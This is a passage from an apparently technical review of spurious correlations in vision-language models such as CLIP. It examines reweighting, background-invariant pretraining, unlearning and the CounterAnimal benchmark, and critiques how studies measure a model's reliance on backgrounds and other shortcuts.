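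The result makes sense because once no image contains the pattern, nothing in training penalises the network for responding to it. Similarly, CLIP already associates polar bears with snow before it is adapted, so leaving snowy photographs out of the 16 used for adaptation may keep the link from growing stronger without weakening it. Retraining CLIP on filtered data would be a better test, but it would mean filtering hundreds of millions of image-text pairs and repeating the whole training.

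Even when the model is retrained from scratch, deleting images changes several things at once. Suppose the training data contain 100 mountain bikes, 90 among trees and ten on a street, and 100 racing bikes, ten among trees and 90 on a street. Deleting the 90 mountain bikes among trees would leave ten mountain bikes against 100 racing bikes, and the model would learn to answer "racing bike" more often regardless of the background. A researcher could break the link between bike and background and keep the classes balanced by keeping ten photographs of each of the four combinations, but this leaves only 40 of the 200 photographs. Any loss of accuracy could come from the smaller dataset, so the matched control is a random selection of 20 mountain bikes and 20 racing bikes from the original data.

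### Reweighting instead of deleting

Giving the rare combinations more weight avoids throwing photographs away. In the example, each mountain bike on a street would count nine times as much as one among trees. But a few photographs then dominate the training. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 36 for the 100 mountain bikes, compared with 20 if the researcher deletes photographs to get the same balance.

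Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, applied this idea to CLIP. They first used CLIP itself to label the cue in each training photograph, by comparing the photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". Each combination of class and cue forms a group *g*, whose photographs receive a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

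where $N_g$ is the size of the group and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class. A small group gets more weight, and so does one that the model finds hard. The researchers then rescaled the weights to give every class the same total, and trained a prompt while both encoders stayed frozen.

They tested the method on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the cue is a land or water background behind a landbird or waterbird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. MetaShift has cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. Papers on such datasets usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by overall accuracy, in percent.

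| Dataset | Unadapted CLIP | Ordinary prompt tuning (CoOp) | Reweighted prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2 / 84.0 | 58.4 / 90.8 | 86.5 / 90.2 |
| CelebA | 82.9 / 85.8 | 23.9 / 94.4 | 88.4 / 89.7 |
| MetaShift | 90.8 / 96.2 | 90.8 / 96.6 | 93.8 / 96.0 |

In CelebA, ordinary prompt tuning raised overall accuracy by almost nine points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 59 points. CLIP performed well on the worst group before tuning, so the tuning caused the drop. Reweighting largely prevented it while using the same photographs and the same frozen image vectors, so those vectors already contained the information needed to recognise blond hair. Overall accuracy was 4.7 points lower with reweighting than with ordinary tuning, as one would expect if the model no longer used gender to predict hair colour.

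But class balance is a confound here too. Blond people are a minority in CelebA, so equal class weights alone should make the model answer "blond" more often and raise its accuracy on any blond group it had been misclassifying. Training another model with balanced classes but unbalanced groups would show how much of the gain comes from breaking the link between hair color and gender.

### Putting the same object on many backgrounds

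Reweighting needs at least a few training photographs that go against the cue. If every waterbird in the training data appears on water and every landbird on land, a model can fit the labels equally well by classifying the background or the bird. Getting it to rely on the bird then requires something from outside the dataset.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, supplied it in an extra stage of training before the classifier saw the correlated data. Their method relies on the observation that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. Across 300,000 pasted-together scenes, the average cosine similarity between the scene vector and this sum was 0.82 for one version of CLIP and 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. If the vectors roughly add up, averaging should cancel out much of what distinguishes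 one background from another.

The researchers cut a bird out of its photograph, pasted it onto ten random backgrounds and averaged the ten image vectors. The result is an "anchor" **a**, in which the bird remains and the backgrounds have blurred into a common average. They then retrained the image encoder $f$ on the same bird against new backgrounds $\hat x_m$, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=1-\cos\big(f(\hat x_m),\mathbf{a}\big)$$

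which is zero when the encoder gives the bird its anchor vector whatever is behind it. After doing this with about 5,000 birds, they froze the encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on Waterbirds. The test set contained all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers.

With a fully correlated training set, worst-group accuracy was 24.5% for ordinary CLIP and 91.8% after the extra stage. A control that used the same pasted images and amount of computation, but an ordinary classification loss, reached 71.4%. Training on birds with random backgrounds therefore accounts for about 47 of the 67 points, and the anchors add the other 20. The anchors may matter less for other versions of CLIP. With OpenAI's original weights, the control reached 87.4% and the anchor method reached 91.1% (standard deviation 4.8 points).

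Both versions had random backgrounds, so this control tests only the anchors. Both were also trained on thousands of photographs from the collection that supplies the birds in Waterbirds, although Zaazou and Thomas excluded the validation and test images. Some of the gain could come from this extra training on the birds. A third version, trained on the same birds pasted onto their usual kind of background, would separate that effect from the effect of the random backgrounds.

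Swapping land and water behind the same birds gave more direct evidence that the encoder came to ignore backgrounds. The researchers measured how far the average image vector moved relative to the normal spread of the vectors. This ratio was 30.4 for ordinary CLIP, 9.8 for the control and 2.2 for the anchor method. The effect also carried over to objects that the extra stage had not included. In one test on natural photographs, all the cars in the training set were on grass and all the trucks were on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with ordinary CLIP, even though the extra stage had included no trucks.

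The method also removed the encoder's ability to recognise scenes. Accuracy on photographs of canyons fell from 92% to 1%, on classrooms from 93% to 0%, and on the ocean from 81% to 1%. That loss may be acceptable for a bird classifier, but it would ruin a model meant for scene datasets such as SUN397. The protection also weakened when Zaazou and Thomas then fine-tuned the whole encoder on the correlated Waterbirds data. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they recommend keeping the encoder frozen.

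A model can do very well on one set of counter-examples and fail on another. One of the paper's ablations replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. But when the classifier had to distinguish two species in natural photographs from CounterAnimal, its average accuracy was 23.1% for one pair of species and 14.7% for another. The paper attributes this to forgetting, but a model that had only forgotten the birds should be right about half the time. The classifier may instead have relied on backgrounds that mostly pointed to the wrong species.

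### Discouraging the model from learning the cue

It is also possible to leave the photographs alone and add a penalty during training. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, fine-tuned all of CLIP on ImageNet while restricting how its response to background words could change. They asked a language model for typical spurious descriptions, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach", and added them to the captions. For each image *i*, let $q_i$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities over such captions, leaving out those of the image's own class, and $\tilde q_i$ the probabilities of the original CLIP. The penalty is

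$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Star}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde q_i\,\|\,q_i\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The fine-tuned model can learn to recognise a husky, but the penalty grows if its response to "a photo of a dog on the beach" drifts away from the original.

StarFT reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.2% on Waterbirds without training on it, compared with 25.9% for the original CLIP and 21.5% for the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The improvement over the original CLIP is a little surprising, because the penalty only keeps the model close to CLIP's original behaviour, including any shortcuts it already used. The model may have learned more about birds from fine-tuning on ImageNet while the penalty kept it from learning new shortcuts.

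Kim and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which the text-deletion experiment lacked. They measured average accuracy on the same four ImageNet variants that Tian and colleagues used to test SAP. Accuracy was 60.6% after fine-tuning without the penalty and 63.2% with the penalty on plain captions. Adding random words to those captions raised it to 63.8%, and adding spurious descriptions instead raised it to 64.2%. So nearly 90% of the gain did not depend on the meaning of the spurious descriptions. Most of the gain came from keeping the model close to the original CLIP, which helps for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. The random-word test covers only the ImageNet variants, and the spurious descriptions might matter more on Waterbirds, where the difficulty comes entirely from the background.

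Waterbirds results are hard to compare between papers, and a result means little without the baseline from the same paper. The worst-group accuracy of unadapted CLIP is 25.7% in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, 25.9% in the StarFT paper, 43.2% in the reweighting study and 51.3% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. The versions of CLIP and the wording of the class descriptions vary, and the baselines differ by up to 25.6 points, which is more than StarFT's gain of 14.3 points.

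### Unlearning the cue in models that answer questions

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals mainly with models that answer questions about images, which often report objects that are not there. Its method, PURGE, continues training on two sets of images. In one version, PURGE-M, the "retain" set shows the object without its usual cue and the "forget" set shows the cue without the object. For the question "Is there a bicycle in the image?", a forget image might show a tree-lined path with nobody on it. The best-performing loss is

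$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P_\theta(y_r)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y_f)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_f)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

For PURGE-M, both $y_r$ and $y_f$ are the answer "yes". The first term makes "yes" more likely when the object is present. The second term falls as the model becomes less likely than the original model $\theta_0$ to answer "yes" when only the cue is present.

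The researchers then tested images that contained the usual surroundings but not the object. The original model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of them, depending on how the researchers had made the images. After PURGE, the rate was 12% to 23%.

A model that had simply learned to say "no" would also do well on this test. PURGE-M could also have taught the opposite shortcut. In its training data, the cue appears only when the object is absent, so the rule "no bicycle if there are trees" would always be correct on that data. Results on POPE, a benchmark with equal numbers of present and absent objects, count against both explanations. LLaVA-1.6-7B reported 96.2% of the present objects, up from 54.5%. Those objects appear in ordinary photographs, usually in their normal surroundings, so a strong opposite shortcut should have lowered the figure.

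POPE can also be used to estimate how much reliance on the surroundings remains. The published accuracy and share of present objects found imply that LLaVA's rate of false reports on POPE was about 20% before PURGE-M and nearly zero after it. In the images with misleading surroundings, the rate after PURGE-M was 20% to 23%. If LLaVA was the model in both tests, the surroundings added about 36 to 45 percentage points to the rate of false reports before training and about 20 afterwards. This estimate is rough because the two tests use different images, but it suggests that PURGE reduced the reliance without eliminating it.

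The paper also counts how many answers changed in each direction for LLaVA, which few of the other studies do.

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 464 | 18 |
| POPE | 4,000 | 940 | 12 |
| AMBER | 4,000 | 1,342 | 14 |

On MM-SpuBench, which tests for spurious correlations, accuracy rose by 18.6 points according to the paper's counts, with a standard error of about 0.8. Those counts imply an accuracy of 78.3% for PURGE-M, but the paper elsewhere reports 71.9%, which would make the gain 12.2 points. The few new errors occurred mainly with small, distant or partly hidden objects. Some loss is expected there, because surroundings help most when the model cannot see the object well.

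It is less clear that unlearning the *cue* produced the large gains. PURGE trains the model on questions about whether an object is present, and POPE uses questions of the same form. The same amount of training on ordinary images, not sorted by cue, might have fixed many of the same errors. An experiment with CLIP on Waterbirds gives some support for this. Worst-group accuracy was 44.9% for the original model, 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on data the researchers derived from Waterbirds, and 79.6% with PURGE-M. Unlearning raised worst-group accuracy only 2.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning, although it had higher overall accuracy, at 90.9% compared with 81.3%.

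### When another shortcut takes over

Suppressing one cue can make a model depend more on the next one. To see how, we can add the rider's clothing as a cue to the earlier example of mountain bikes and racing bikes. Suppose the background points to the right class in 90% of photographs, the clothing in 85% and the shape of the bicycle in 80%, and that their errors are independent within each class. An ideal classifier then picks the class that at least two of the three cues point to. Without the background, it follows the clothing whenever clothing and shape disagree.

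| Test photographs | Accuracy with all three | Accuracy without the background |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 85% |
| Background conflicts with the class | 68% | 85% |
| Clothing conflicts with the class | 72% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only photographs with misleading backgrounds would see a gain of 17 points and might conclude that the model had become more robust, even though it now failed on photographs with misleading clothing. Khani and Liang measured a much milder case in CelebA, where removing hair colour made their network depend more on earrings.

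The added images can introduce new shortcuts. Tian and colleagues tried making SAS's pictures of the cue by masking the object in the original photographs. Average accuracy on new categories was 73.67%, barely above the 73.07% without SAS. Filling in the masked area with a plausible background raised it to 75.60%, and generated pictures gave the highest accuracy, 76.36%. They suspect that the altered photographs contain new spurious features. A model could, for instance, use a bicycle-shaped hole to recognise the "trees" category without learning anything about bicycles. They noticed a related problem with pictures from LAION, a large collection of web images, where the closest match for "snowforest", a cue for snowmobiles, also showed a tent and a bag.

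StarFT includes a small test of countering several cues at once. With penalties for background, texture and resolution words together, average accuracy on the ImageNet variants was 64.8%, compared with 64.4% for background words alone, while accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 82.9% to 82.4%. Accuracy on the variants cannot show whether the model switched from one cue to another, because nobody has sorted the variants' images by cue. Testing for such a switch would require photographs labeled separately for each cue, including cues that the training did not target.

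## Natural counter-example photographs and why they are harder

Researchers can also test a model, without changing it or its training, on real photographs of objects in unusual surroundings. Low accuracy on these photographs is a practical problem whatever its cause, but the cause is hard to establish because a photograph of a polar bear on grass differs from one of a polar bear on snow in more than the ground.

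Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a widely used collection of this kind, for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. It contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with each kind shown against two backgrounds. One version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. Across all 45 animals, its average accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easier backgrounds to 37.0% on the harder ones.

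### How Wang and colleagues chose the groups

The researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels or several kinds of animal, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or took up little of the picture. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as water, snow, tree and human (for example, a beetle on somebody's hand).

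In the last step, the researchers used a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M image collection, to choose the backgrounds. They measured its accuracy on each animal separately for each background, then took one group of photographs from the background with the highest accuracy and the other from the background with the lowest. They kept only animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points.

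The first version of *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024) called the groups "common" and "counter". The final version calls them "easy" and "hard", which describes the procedure better, but the older names are still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the collection, describes the common group as animals in their typical habitat. That description doesn't fit the jaguars, whose "common" background is water and whose "counter" background is trees.

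Wang and colleagues checked whether the easy backgrounds are the usual ones by searching a larger LAION collection for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their table and the hard one for seven, including jaguars and arctic foxes. Mink had one photograph of each. This supports the idea that CLIP does better on backgrounds it has seen more often, but many of the counts are tiny, such as one flamingo on water and none in the sky.

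### Selecting photographs by the tested model's errors

This way of choosing groups exaggerates the gap for the model used to choose them. Suppose the background made no difference, and CLIP's true accuracy on an animal was 50% on each of four backgrounds. With 150 photographs per background, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, and the highest of the four would exceed the lowest by 8.4 points on average. Most such animals would pass the five-point threshold and enter the collection with a gap due only to chance.

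The actual drop of 30.2 points is much too large to be explained by chance alone. An ablation by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how much the selection adds to the drop. They built a second collection, CounterAnimal-I, in the same way, except that they chose the backgrounds with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the drop in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points.

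| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the CounterAnimal groups) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-34 | 17.3 | 24.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the CounterAnimal-I groups) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ResNet-101 | 13.6 | 22.9 |

On CounterAnimal, ResNet-50's drop in accuracy falls between those of the smaller and larger ResNets, as expected. On CounterAnimal-I, which was selected partly using ResNet-50, its drop is about three points larger than the smaller model's and five points larger than the larger model's. The two CLIP models have the same drop on CounterAnimal-I, but on CounterAnimal the drop is almost seven points larger for the one used to select the photographs. Real differences between their training data may explain some of that gap.

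Choosing the backgrounds on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the part of the gap that is due to chance. But a search for low accuracy would still find photographs that are hard for reasons other than the background. A flamingo against the sky, for example, is usually flying with its neck stretched out, and it may also be far away. If CLIP struggles with flying flamingos, the search picks "sky" as the counter background even if CLIP ignores the sky completely.

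Other models may also do worse on the same photographs, so a drop in accuracy across many models does not show whether the cause is a learned association with the background or the difficulty of the photographs. Wang and colleagues list the easiest background for both CLIP and the ResNet-50 for nine animals, and it is the same for both models in eight of them. Both training sets may contain the same associations, or some backgrounds may come with clearer photographs.

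### Comparing models with different accuracy

Nearly all the ImageNet-trained models had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal than CLIP models of similar size, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features it captures. On CounterAnimal-I, the CLIP models mostly had the smaller drops. Wang and colleagues attribute this to web images and ImageNet containing different spurious correlations, which give each kind of model different weaknesses. That is plausible, but the selection effect would push the results in the same direction.

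The size of a drop also depends on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the odds of a correct answer are always 2.5 times as high in the common group as in the counter group. A model with 70% accuracy on the common group would then lose 21.7 points on the counter group, one with 90% would lose 11.7, and one with 98% would lose only 2.9. The more accurate models would look more robust even though the odds fell by the same factor for all three.

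This matters for the finding that larger CLIP models are more robust. Among the models trained on the LAION-2B collection, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. But the odds of a correct answer are 2.4 times as high in the common group for the smaller model and 2.1 times as high for the larger one, a much less impressive difference. (This is approximate, because the published accuracies are averages over animals.)

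To account for general accuracy, researchers often plot many models' accuracy on the unusual images against their accuracy on the ordinary ones and fit a line. A model above the line does better on the unusual images than its accuracy on the ordinary ones predicts, and researchers call this advantage effective robustness. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), two CLIP models were well above the line for standard networks on several variants of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions about model size and data quality held when they used effective robustness.

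A simpler check is to compare pairs of models that do about equally well on the common group. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, first on the common group and then on the counter group. DataComp is a more carefully filtered collection of web images.

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 → 56.6 | 73.5 → 56.6 |
| ImageNet VGG-11 | 73.4 → 56.1 | 73.8 → 46.7 |
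| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 → 70.3 | 81.7 → 67.6 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 → 75.0 | 85.1 → 66.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 → 79.9 | 88.9 → 77.1 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 → 81.5 | 89.9 → 77.2 |

On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet model's advantage on the counter group ranges from zero to almost five points. On CounterAnimal-I, the CLIP model is ahead by ten points in the first pair, and the two models are level in the last. These numbers don't show that either kind of model relies less on backgrounds in general.

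CLIP did better than linear classifiers on a different kind of test in *From What to How* (2025), which measured how well models separate real examples of a category from images that contain only something spuriously associated with it. But CLIP did much worse when a category name was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Ambiguous names may also lower CLIP's accuracy somewhat on CounterAnimal, since "jaguar" is also a make of car. An ImageNet model doesn't have this problem because it learns categories from labelled photographs and doesn't use their names.

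Neither matching nor odds can correct for every difference. Errors unrelated to the photograph make a model look robust because they shrink the drop in accuracy. The accuracy of MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images, dropped by only 8.3 points, but it recognised just 48.0% of the animals in the common group, even when choosing from 20 names instead of 1,000. If the DataComp version of CLIP failed to give a usable answer to half the photographs at random, its accuracies would be 44.6% and 40.0%, a drop of under five points, although it would use backgrounds exactly as before.

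### Masking the background

If the background causes the gap, removing it from both groups should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tried this without retraining anything. They used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions, one for each object. For each region, they replaced the rest of the picture with grey, cropped the picture around the region and enlarged it to the original size. CLIP then classified the most suitable of these pictures.

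For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. On the simplest reading, the background accounts for 6.5 of the original 15.0 points (43%), and the rest remains because the animals in the counter group are harder to recognise for other reasons. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor but may not be the main one.

The researchers chose the picture for which CLIP gave the *correct* label the highest probability. They present this as a way to test the masks, since nobody would know the label in practice. But it gives CLIP several chances to be right, which alone can narrow the gap between groups because the group with more errors has more room to improve. The choice could also widen the gap. If snow alone raises the probability CLIP gives to "polar bear", the selected region might be the snow, and the background would still raise accuracy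 in the common group.

A version that doesn't use the true label picks the region using the uncertainty of five CLIP models. It left a gap of 8.8 points, so access to the label made little difference here. The quality of the masks mattered more. With masks from another method, FT-Dinosaur, the gap was 12.7 points even when the true label guided the choice of region.

Cropping is a bigger problem for the interpretation. It makes every animal fill the frame, so it removes differences in size as well as the background. If animals in the counter group tend to be smaller, cropping alone would have closed part of the gap, and the background's share would be less than 6.5 points. But an animal among branches is harder to cut out cleanly than one on open water. Poor masks in the counter group would keep the gap larger and make the background seem less important than it is. A useful control would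 crop the same rectangle around the animal but leave the background inside it. Any further change after greying out that background would be due to masking alone.

The researchers also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the mask as an additional input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. AlphaCLIP still receives the background, and the mask only marks where to focus, so this is not, as the paper says, a case in which a large gap remains after removing the background entirely. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with AlphaCLIP and 96.0% with grey backgrounds, and Rubinstein and colleagues themselves take the difference as a sign that backgrounds still affect AlphaCLIP.

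Even the small reduction in the accuracy gap for AlphaCLIP may not show that it relies less on the spurious cue. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the common group and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the counter group, which narrowed the gap from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But the odds of a correct answer were 2.3 times as high in the common group as in the counter group before, and 2.4 times as high after, so a general rise in accuracy would explain the narrower gap.

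### Tracing errors to parts of the image

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked at individual errors instead. They object that CounterAnimal divides images by CLIP's accuracy and then treats the difference in accuracy as evidence about backgrounds. The objection is fair, although CounterAnimal sorted whole backgrounds rather than individual photographs, and the CLIP model used for the sorting still misclassified a third of the common group.

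Their method groups similar patches of an image into seven clusters, blocks CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time and records how much the image's similarity to a category name falls. The result is a heatmap of the regions that support that category. For each error, they made the heatmap for the category that CLIP wrongly chose and compared it with masks of the foreground and the background. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong category in each foreground-driven error looked similar to the right one.

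CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group. The paper attributes 6.23% and 7.26% to the background, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all images or of the errors. They must be shares of the errors, because confusion between similar categories accounts for 60.4% in the same breakdown, which is more than CLIP's error rate in either group.

Multiplying the two figures shows that the background misled CLIP on 2.0% of the images in the common group and 3.4% in the counter group. These errors therefore explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, or about a tenth. That is far less than the 43% from masking, although the two studies used different CLIP models.

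Much of this disagreement may come from the rule that assigns errors. A heatmap can only highlight something that is in the picture. If snow normally helps CLIP to recognise a polar bear, CLIP may confuse a polar bear on grass with another species of bear. The heatmap will highlight the animal, so the rule will attribute the error to the foreground and to the similarity between species, even though CLIP would have recognised the bear on snow. Masking would detect this kind of reliance because it also removes the snow from photographs in the common group.

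The rule can also miss a background that is in the picture and tips the balance. In a made-up example, a white bear stands on grass, and each part of the picture adds something to the similarity scores:

| Category | From the animal | From the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Brown bear | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

CLIP wrongly answers "brown bear" for an animal photographed on grass. The heatmap for that answer falls mostly on the animal, so the error counts as foreground-driven, even though CLIP would have answered correctly without the grass. It would be better to map the difference between the scores for "brown bear" and the correct label, or to hide the background and see whether the error disappears.

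To make the masks, the researchers asked the segmentation model for the animal and for "foreground objects", so that a distracting object such as a bucket would not count as background. But some counter photographs in CounterAnimal show a beetle, cicada or lizard on a person, and a hand could easily count as a foreground object too. An error caused by the hand would then be left out of the background total.

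A later check also suggests that the method's figures are too low. The supplement to the published version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), applies the heatmaps to CLIP's errors on Waterbirds. On average, only 16% of the heatmap fell on the background. This was about four times the share for another method, TextSpan, so the heatmaps do pick up backgrounds. But if misleading backgrounds caused most of those errors, a rule based on where most of the heatmap lies would still miss many of them. The supplement also reports that 41 people preferred these heatmaps in 91.2% of comparisons, which shows that the maps look sensible but not that they identify what caused an error.

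The background's share of the gap is therefore uncertain. A tenth is probably too low because the error analysis cannot count missing cues, and 43% includes any effect of making the animals the same size.

### What else differs between the groups

Data cleaning removed photographs with tiny or mostly hidden animals from CounterAnimal, but it did not match the two groups for animal size. Size differences among the remaining photographs can still affect accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' edited images, shrinking the object cut the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0%.

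Pose changes along with the background for many animals. Vultures in the sky have their wings spread, while those in trees are perched and may be partly hidden by branches. CLIP recognised 87.8% of the vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. For flamingos, accuracy was instead lower in the sky than on water. Matching the vulture photographs for pose would be difficult because vultures in the sky are almost always flying.

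Confusion between similar species raises the error rate in both groups, but it can also widen the gap between them. CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including many kinds of snake and lizard. A small loss of evidence may not matter when a photograph clearly shows the markings that separate a king snake from a garter snake, but it can change the answer when grass covers half of them. The background then causes the error by hiding part of the animal, even if CLIP has learned no association between king snakes and bare earth.

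Image quality may differ too, and so may cues that people cannot see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. In about 40 million LAION images with camera data, the settings varied with the subject. Images with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than images of plots of land, and exposure times differed between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens. A model could therefore use the traces a camera leaves as weak evidence about the subject.

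To test whether CLIP-style training exploits the link between subject and camera settings, the researchers trained models on three sets of 6.4 million images in which that link was stronger than usual, normal or weaker. The models then had to match a query picture to a picture of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. Their success depended more on whether the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query when the link in training was stronger, and tended to depend on it less when the link was weaker.

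Stojnić and colleagues did not design this as a test of CounterAnimal, but its groups may well differ in this way. People probably photograph a flying pelican with a long lens and a beetle on their hand with a phone. Masking the background would not remove this cue, because the camera's traces are also in the animal's pixels. The 8.5 points that remained after Rubinstein and colleagues masked the backgrounds may therefore reflect both reliance on other shortcuts and harder photographs.

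### Other ways to sort natural photographs

Several methods sort photographs by the spurious cue instead of by the model's accuracy. *Spuriosity Rankings*, a 2023 paper by Moayeri and colleagues, ranks the images in a category by how strongly they activate a separate network's features for a spurious cue. Researchers can then compare accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. FewSTAB, a 2024 benchmark for classifiers that learn from a few examples, uses a vision-language model to find attributes in the images, then selects training and test images so that relying on those attributes leads to wrong answers.

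SpurLens, from 2025, extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. A language model suggests possible cues for an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by whether the cue is visible. SpurLens then compares how often the model being tested recognises the object in photographs with and without the cue. It also measures how often that model reports the object when the cue is present but the object is not.

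Sorting photographs by whether they show the cue avoids choosing them because the tested model got them wrong, especially if an unrelated model does the sorting. But the two groups may still differ in difficulty, and either could be harder. For example, a photograph that clearly shows trees behind a mountain bike is often a wide shot with a small bicycle, while one without trees may be a close-up. The photographs without trees could then be easier, which would hide some of the model's reliance on trees.

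The counter group that Tian and colleagues selected for low similarity to the spurious attributes may also include photographs that are hard to classify for other reasons. A dark or blurred photograph, for example, may have low similarity to "trees" and "road" because it has low similarity to almost any description. Such photographs may account for some of the group's low accuracy before the deletion.

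The before-and-after comparison is more reliable because it uses the same photographs both times. The difficulty of the photographs can't explain why accuracy rose, though it could affect how much it rose.

Any improvement in the descriptions may raise accuracy more on the photographs without the cue, for example because more of them are close-ups that show the wheels clearly. To test this, researchers could select another group in the same way but with attributes unrelated to the category, such as "tablecloth" for mountain bikes. They could also match each photograph without trees to one with trees in which the bicycle is about the same size and an unrelated model is equally likely to recognise it. If deleting "trees" raised accuracy more on the photographs without trees than on either comparison group, the difference would be much easier to attribute to the cue.

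## Edited images and measurements inside the model

If a researcher paints out the trees behind a mountain bike and runs the model again, the bike stays the same, and any change in the scores must come from the edit. This comes much closer to measuring the model's reliance on the trees than comparing different photographs, which differ in other ways too. Comparing the scores also reveals changes too small to alter the model's answer.

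An edit rarely changes only the cue. Painting out trees can leave a smear or an odd edge around the wheels, and the model may react to that, so the researcher also needs a matched control.

### Erasing an object but not its companions

Mohammad and Younis subtract the error under a control edit from the error under a misleading one. They measure error as the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, rather than by counting wrong answers. To measure reliance on scene context, they took 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They erased every instance of one object with an inpainting program, which fills a hole to match its surroundings. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. Once the mouse is erased, the correct answer to "Is there a mouse in the image?" is "no", but the monitor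 and keyboard still suggest "yes". The control question might ask about a giraffe. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for the mouse and 0.05 for the giraffe, its reliance score for this photograph is 0.55. The actual average over 30 models was 0.27.

Both questions concern the same edited image, so general damage from the editing should largely cancel out, but a trace of the mouse, such as its shadow, would not. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 images. Without those images, average reliance fell from 0.274 to 0.228, so it must have been about 0.46 in the 20 images. Traces of the object could explain the higher figure, but the surroundings can mislead a detector too. If they did, dropping these images also discards some of the clearest examples of reliance on context. Dropping them hardly changed the ranking of the models.

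Mohammad and Younis also made placebo edits, filling in object-sized patches of background with no labelled object. On the two models they tested, a placebo typically moved the log-odds of "yes" by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8, about ten times as much. This comparison may understate the artefacts' importance, because erasing a mouse should greatly change the answer to a question about a mouse. Reliance is the probability of "yes" that remains after the object is erased. For an undecided model, an upward shift of 0.4 in the log-odds raises that probability from 50% to 60%, which matters when average reliance is 27 points. However, the shifts probably differ in direction between images, and would then partly cancel out over 100 photographs.

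### Predicting errors on photographs nobody has edited

A measurement made on edited images is more convincing if it predicts errors on ordinary ones. Mohammad and Younis tested this on three datasets. The first has 558 questions about COCO photographs, each asking about an absent object that the scene suggests. The second, DASH-B, contains web images that other researchers selected because models report absent objects in them. The third, SCAM, shows objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else. For SCAM, Mohammad and Younis measured reliance by pasting a misleading word onto the source images, with the correct word as the control.

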